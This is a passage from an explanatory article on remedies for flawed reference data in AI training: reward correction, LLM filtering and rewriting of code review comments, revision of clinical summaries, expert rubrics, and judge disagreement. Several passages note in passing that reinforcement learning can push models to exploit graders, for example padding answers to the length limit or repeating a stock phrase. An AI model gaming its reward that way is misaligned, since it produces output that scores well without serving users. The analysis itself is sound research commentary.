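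It isn't clear that these gains came from removing errors. Without the division, a correction with constant rates multiplies every advantage by 1 / (1 − *p* − *n*), so some of the benefit may come from stronger updates. In a test with simulated errors, a small Llama model scored 71.0 per cent with corrected rewards but 65.7 per cent with a perfect grader, which removing errors can't explain. By the team's own argument, the correction should change nothing when the usual division is used, but when the team tested this, accuracy with one grader fell from 76.5 to 72.8 per cent. Differences between training runs may therefore be as large as some of the gains.

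The main obstacle with archived records is that error rates vary from case to case, whereas El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of rates for all problems. In the earlier example of 1,000 X-rays, *p* and *n* were both 0.04 overall but 0.8 for the 50 X-rays with a small fracture. On those 50, correcting with the overall rates raises the average reward for omitting the fracture from 0.8 to 0.83 and lowers the average reward for mentioning it from 0.2 to 0.17, so the model still learns to omit it.

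The right rates would give 0 for the omission and 1 for the correct report. But to apply them, the developer would have to know which X-rays show a small fracture, and could then correct those references instead. This may partly explain why an adjustment for known error rates didn't reliably help when Zhu and Kang tried it on human mistakes.

### Filtering out bad references

If correcting the reward doesn't work, the next simplest remedy is to delete the worst references. Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025), in *Too Noisy To Learn*, did this with CodeReviewer, a dataset of code review comments. They labelled 270 randomly chosen comments by hand and judged 172 (64 per cent) to be valid, meaning that the comment clearly identified a problem and what to change. They then had three language models filter the same comments, and 66 to 85 per cent of the comments kept were valid, depending on the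 model.

| Filter | Comments kept | Valid comments among those kept | Valid comments discarded | Noisy comments discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74 | 63 (85%) | 109 of 172 | 87 of 98 |
| Llama 3 | 194 | 146 (75%) | 26 of 172 | 50 of 98 |

GPT-3.5 produced the cleaner dataset, but it discarded more valid comments than noisy ones. Llama 3 kept most of the valid comments but also about half of the noisy ones.

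On the full training set of 117,739 comments, GPT-3.5 removed 66 per cent and Llama 3 removed 25 per cent. A review model fine-tuned on the original data had a BLEU score of 5.73 on the test set, compared with 6.04 when fine-tuned on GPT-3.5's selection and 5.97 on Llama 3's. Models trained on random selections of the same sizes scored 5.63, so the improvement came from which comments the filters kept. On test comments that people had judged valid, training on GPT-3.5's selection raised the score from 6.17 to 6.97.

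These scores are low on BLEU's scale of 0 to 100, so human ratings are more informative. Two researchers rated the models' comments on 100 code changes without knowing which model had generated them. Training on GPT-3.5's selection raised average informativeness from 3.44 to 4.27 out of 5, and relevance from 2.48 to 2.77 out of 3. In one case, the human reviewer had asked for names in camel case, which uses capital letters instead of underscores to separate words. The model trained on the original data generated "What is the purpose of this line?", while the model trained on GPT-3.5's selection generated a correct request to rename a variable.

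Part of this improvement follows from how the team defined a good comment. The rating guidelines gave low marks to comments that only asked for an explanation, and the filters aimed to remove such comments. The paper's example of noise is "Why do we have this flag?" Removing these questions makes sense if the model is meant to suggest changes. But reviewers often ask why because they doubt the change, and a model trained without such questions may not ask when it should.

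The filters don't check whether a comment is correct, so a clear request for a harmful change counts as valid. They are also unlikely to catch comments that depend on another file. The most precise filter used only the comment, and adding the diff lowered GPT-3.5's precision from 85 to 76 per cent.

Filtering is attractive mainly because it is cheap. Cleaning the dataset with GPT-3.5 took 39 hours and cost $50. Liu and colleagues estimate that people would have charged $25,600, although their assumed 2,000 hours at $8 an hour would come to $16,000. Filtering can also help even if it misses some wrong references. In Zhu and Kang's experiments, accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong references rose, with a loss of 1.5 per cent when a tenth were wrong and 9.8 per cent when all were.

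### Rewriting for style

Rewriting can keep comments that a filter would discard. In *Harnessing Large Language Models for Curated Code Reviews*, Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2025) used 176,613 comments from the same source to build CuREV. Llama 3.1 scored each comment, and the team removed 5,895 as irrelevant, including "This is gross". Llama then rewrote the other 170,718 to be clearer, shorter and more polite, with instructions not to change their meaning.

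In one paper, researchers fine-tuned one copy of a coding model on reviewers' original comments and another on versions rewritten by Llama. The first copy had a BLEU score of 7.71 and the second 11.26, which the paper reports as a 46 per cent improvement. However, the first copy was tested on how closely it matched the reviewers' comments, and the second on how closely it matched Llama's. The result shows that Llama's comments are easier to predict, but not that the second copy writes better reviews.

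The rewritten comments are easier to predict partly because 126,340 of them, or 74 per cent, begin with "consider". A model can therefore usually predict the first word correctly without using the code.

Another test gives better evidence. The team gave the coding model, without further training, a code change and either the original or the rewritten reviewer's comment, and asked it to revise the code. They compared the result with the programmers' own revision, which was the same for both versions of the comment. Exact matches rose from 408 with the original comments to 445 with the rewritten ones. This was a rise of only 2.0 to 2.2 per cent of 20,000 cases, but a broader measure of code similarity also rose, from 0.36 to 0.44. Rewriting therefore seems to make comments somewhat easier to act on.

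#### A more selective version

A journal accepted the team's follow-up, *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness*, in July 2026. In it, Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui (2026) acknowledge that the repeated "consider" may have inflated the earlier BLEU score. For the new dataset, CuREV+, they left 92,894 comments unchanged because Llama had rated them clear, concise and polite. Llama rewrote the other 77,824, each time with ten randomly chosen good comments by human reviewers as style examples.

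| | Original | CuREV | CuREV+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments beginning with "consider" | Not reported | 126,340 | 10,797 |
| Comments that prescribe a change | 62.6% | 90.2% | 92.2% |
| BLEU of the trained model, against its own version | 7.71 | 11.26 | 11.05 |
| Exact matches when revising code | 408 | 445 | 463 |

CuREV+ is much less repetitive than CuREV, and it was slightly more useful for revising code. It is still uncertain whether it reads like human writing, because the team compared its variety only with CuREV's, not with the original comments', and did not ask developers how natural it seemed. "To improve code" and "for better code" each appear more than 4,000 times, so Llama may have replaced one stock phrase with several.

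The new dataset also keeps "Why was this change made?" as a good comment, although it would count as noise under Liu and colleagues' definition. The two teams wanted different things from a reviewer, and a developer has to choose between those goals whatever cleaning method they use.

#### How a rewriting model adds its own habits

Rewriting a review comment can change its meaning. One reviewer complained about a project's ID numbers and asked whether −1 or 0 should indicate an invalid ID. CuREV's version recommends 0 and cites "standard error handling conventions", which the reviewer had not mentioned. The CuREV+ version recommends neither number and suggests a more explicit value or an exception. In another case, a rewrite changed "you need to use" a certain function to "Consider using" it, which makes a requirement sound like an option.

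A single rewriter's habits can also be harder to remove than those of the original writers. The comments in CodeReviewer came from more than 1,000 software repositories, so one reviewer's favourite phrase has little influence on a model that learns from all of them. If one language model rewrites every comment, the phrases it uses most often appear throughout the references. Reinforcement learning with a similarity grader could then push a phrase found in 74 per cent of the references into every output.

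A single rewriter also tends to err in the same direction each time, so its mistakes don't cancel out. A developer can limit the damage by rewriting only the references that need it, using several different models, and comparing the most common phrases before and after.

### Revising unsupported sentences

Better wording doesn't help when a reference contains facts that the model can't know. *Learning to Revise References for Faithful Summarization* (Adams et al., 2022) describes a method for revising the content of such references. The models are old, but the method is still a useful example.

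The task was to describe a patient's hospital stay using the notes clinicians had written before the discharge summary. The reference was the part of the discharge summary that describes the stay. On average, the model received 703 sentences of notes, and the reference had 23.5. Only 41 per cent of the reference sentences passed an automatic test for support, which left 59 per cent to revise.

Many of the unsupported sentences were probably true. In one, a doctor had written that a chest tube came out "without complications". The notes recorded the removal but not whether there were complications.

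The repair had three steps:

- **Alignment.** For each reference sentence, a program looked for the few sentences in the notes that best covered its content, choosing them one at a time. It counted the reference sentence as supported if the notes contained all its medical terms and its BERTScore precision against the chosen sentences was at least 0.75.
- **Corruption.** The team had no examples of unsupported sentences with correct revisions, so they made some in reverse. They took the 417,318 supported sentences and had a language model damage them by deleting some text and swapping medical terms for related ones. The damaged sentence still read naturally, and the original served as its correct revision.
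- **Contrastive training.** Another model, the reviser, received a damaged sentence with the matching notes and learned to give the original a high probability. It also learned to give bad revisions, such as a different damaged version, a low probability. In some examples, the input was an unrelated sentence from the same summary, which taught the reviser to disregard a hopeless sentence and describe the notes instead.

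The reviser then wrote ten versions of each of the 595,300 unsupported sentences, varying how closely they copied the notes, and the team automatically picked one version of each. One original sentence described a coughing patient who had received two cough medicines that weren't in the matching notes. The revision kept the cough, dropped the medicines and added that the patient had been on BiPAP, a machine that helps with breathing.

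The team compared models trained on the original references, on a filtered set without the worst-supported summaries, and on the revised references. A clinician also rated summaries of ten patients' stays on a scale of 1 to 5.

| References used in training | Medical terms in the output without support | Output sentences judged to follow from the notes | Supported reference terms included | Clinician's rating for consistency with the notes | Clinician's rating for coherence |
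|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8% | 48.4% | 48.2% | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Filtered | 18.4% | 61.6% | 46.9% | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Revised | 5.6% | 76.3% | 57.1% | 3.5 | 2.7 |

Filtering halved the share of unsupported terms but slightly reduced how much important content the model included. Revision improved both. However, the automatic measures resemble the ones the team used to select the revisions, and the clinician saw a much smaller difference between filtering and revision.

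A simpler repair, which replaced each unsupported sentence with the closest sentence from the notes, also did well. Only 5.4 per cent of the trained model's medical terms lacked support, so most of the gain came from using supported text, whether copied or rewritten. The copied text had other problems, such as note headings and long lists of measurements, and it covered less of the important content (52.4 per cent).

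The drop in coherence probably came from revising each sentence without considering its place in the summary. Revision can also delete true facts. The new reference no longer mentions the cough medicines, though the patient may have received them. Omitting them is appropriate for a model that sees only these notes, but a hospital that wants medicines in its summaries has to give the model the medication records.

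Later work suggests treating the automatic scores with some caution. In a thesis, Adams describes an expert review of generated summaries that found incorrect claims and critical omissions that existing measures had missed. Adams also reports that newer language models, fine-tuned for the same task, still invented many medical terms. They did better when they had to choose important terms from the notes before writing each sentence.

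### Answers and rubrics written for the purpose

A developer can also keep the cases and ask experts for new references. OpenAI has done this in two ways to evaluate models. For HealthBench, physicians wrote criteria for judging answers in health conversations. For GDPval, experienced professionals created tasks based on their own work and supplied the finished documents. Other professionals then compared those documents with a model's without knowing which was which.

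Having experts write new references for AI training avoids many of the archive's flaws. The experts can work from the same input as the model, don't have to consider insurers or lawyers, and can indicate which details matter.

A rubric accepts any wording but gives no credit for useful observations outside its criteria. A finished answer is more complete, but a similarity grader would again reward copying its style. Blind comparison avoids both problems because the judge can prefer an answer that the expert didn't think of. However, every new output has to be judged, which makes human experts impractical as judges for reinforcement learning.

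The main drawback of all three is how much expert time they take. Suppose a radiologist needs five minutes to write a new report for an X-ray. Replacing all 226,759 reports in MIMIC-CXR would take about 18,900 hours, or more than nine years of full-time work, and each new report would still be one person's reading. Experts' time is better spent on a trustworthy test set, on disputed cases, and on the kinds of case the archive handles badly.

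Experts also bring habits from their own hospitals and firms. A task tidied up for an evaluation may be easier than ordinary work, where the request is vague and many of the files are out of date.

### Disagreement among rubric judges

Training on a rubric usually requires a language model to judge thousands of outputs against it. In *Judging the Judges* (October 2026), Liu, Harrington and colleagues tested how much the choice of judge matters. They trained copies of the same small model on the same medical rubrics with five different judges, each of which read the whole rubric and gave each output a single rating.

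On HealthBench, the trained copies scored from 0.296 to 0.339, depending on the judge, compared with 0.257 for the untrained model. The gap between the best and worst trained copies was about half the best copy's gain over the untrained model. The team also compared three of the judges by topic. Training with DeepSeek-V3.1 gave the best results on emergency referrals and communication, while training with GPT-4o-mini gave the best results on data tasks and expressing uncertainty.

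Training with some judges made answers longer. After training with gpt-oss-120b as the judge, 97 per cent of the model's answers reached a limit of about 4,000 characters, up from 4 per cent. With answers cut off at that limit, the model scored 0.208 on a sample of HealthBench questions, below the 0.266 it scored before training. With a much higher limit, it scored 0.322 on the larger set. A length penalty fixed most of this for GPT-4o-mini without lowering the score.

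Averaging two judges' ratings worked no better than using the better judge alone. The team got better results when it also ignored outputs on which the judges strongly disagreed. If the ratings differed by more than 30 per cent of the scale, it replaced the output's reward with the average for the rest of its group, which made the advantage zero, so the output had no effect on training. Combining this with a method that gave more weight to the more confident judge raised the score to 0.364.

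The improvement may be fragile. In a test with another pair of judges on a sample of questions, the score was 0.314 when no outputs were ignored. A threshold of 30 per cent raised it to 0.330, but thresholds of 25 and 35 per cent lowered it to 0.301 and 0.273. On a set of difficult science questions, the best combination scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, a difference that was not statistically significant.

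The team acknowledges that ignoring disputed outputs is also risky, because one judge may have noticed a dangerous error that the other missed, and the model then learns nothing from that output. A developer could ask experts to review a sample of these disputes, which are likely to include the cases where the rubric is unclear.

### Later outcomes

Later events can sometimes show whether a record was right. If a biopsy finds cancer in a spot on a lung, a developer can check a model's reading of the X-ray against that result rather than the radiologist's report. Similarly, the knee network was trained on patients' pain instead of radiologists' grades.

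A bug that comes back is harder to use because it suggests that the merged repair was inadequate but provides little information about a different patch that a model might write. However, programmers often add a new test when they repair the bug again. If the first repair worked for an empty list but crashed on a list with one item, the new test can catch any patch with the same fault. The benchmark developer can add it to the hidden tests, where it is much more useful than a label marking the gold patch as failed.

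Outcomes take time to arrive, and someone has to link them to the original records. Outcomes are also missing for many cases, which is the selective labels problem again. If a bug does not recur, that may only mean that few people use that part of the program.

Timing can also make a reference wrong. Suppose radiologists call 100 patients' X-rays normal, and all 100 patients turn out to have lung cancer two years later. If the cancer was visible on only 30 of the original X-rays, labelling all 100 positive trains the model to report cancer on 70 images that don't show it, while leaving them all negative trains it to miss the cancer on the other 30. Radiologists can reread the images to find those 30, but a faint shadow is easier to see once they know the patient had cancer. Hiding the outcomes and mixing in X-rays from patients who stayed healthy reduces this bias.

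### Matching the remedy to the flaw

An archive usually has several of these flaws, so a developer may need more than one remedy.

| Flaw | Remedy to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Information missing from the input | Supply it, or revise the reference to fit the input | Revision deletes true facts or makes the text less coherent |
| House style | Grade extracted facts, or rewrite selected references in varied styles | The rewriting model adds its own habits |
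| A local convention | State it in the task if somebody depends on it, and otherwise stop testing for it | The instruction gives away the solution, or the looser test accepts wrong repairs |
| Empty defensive wording | Delete it after comparing it with second readings and outcomes | The developer deletes a real warning |
| Vague or irrelevant comments | Filter them out | The filter also discards useful comments |
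| Random grading errors | Train for longer or use more cases | Training costs more |
| Findings that the archive tends to omit | Have experts reread the evidence for the affected kinds of case | The experts are expensive and may share the same blind spot |
| Cases on which experts differ | Record the split, or write a rubric for the points they agree on | Different judges apply the rubric differently |
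| A conclusion that later events can test | Use the outcome as the reference | Outcomes are missing for some cases, or reflect later changes |
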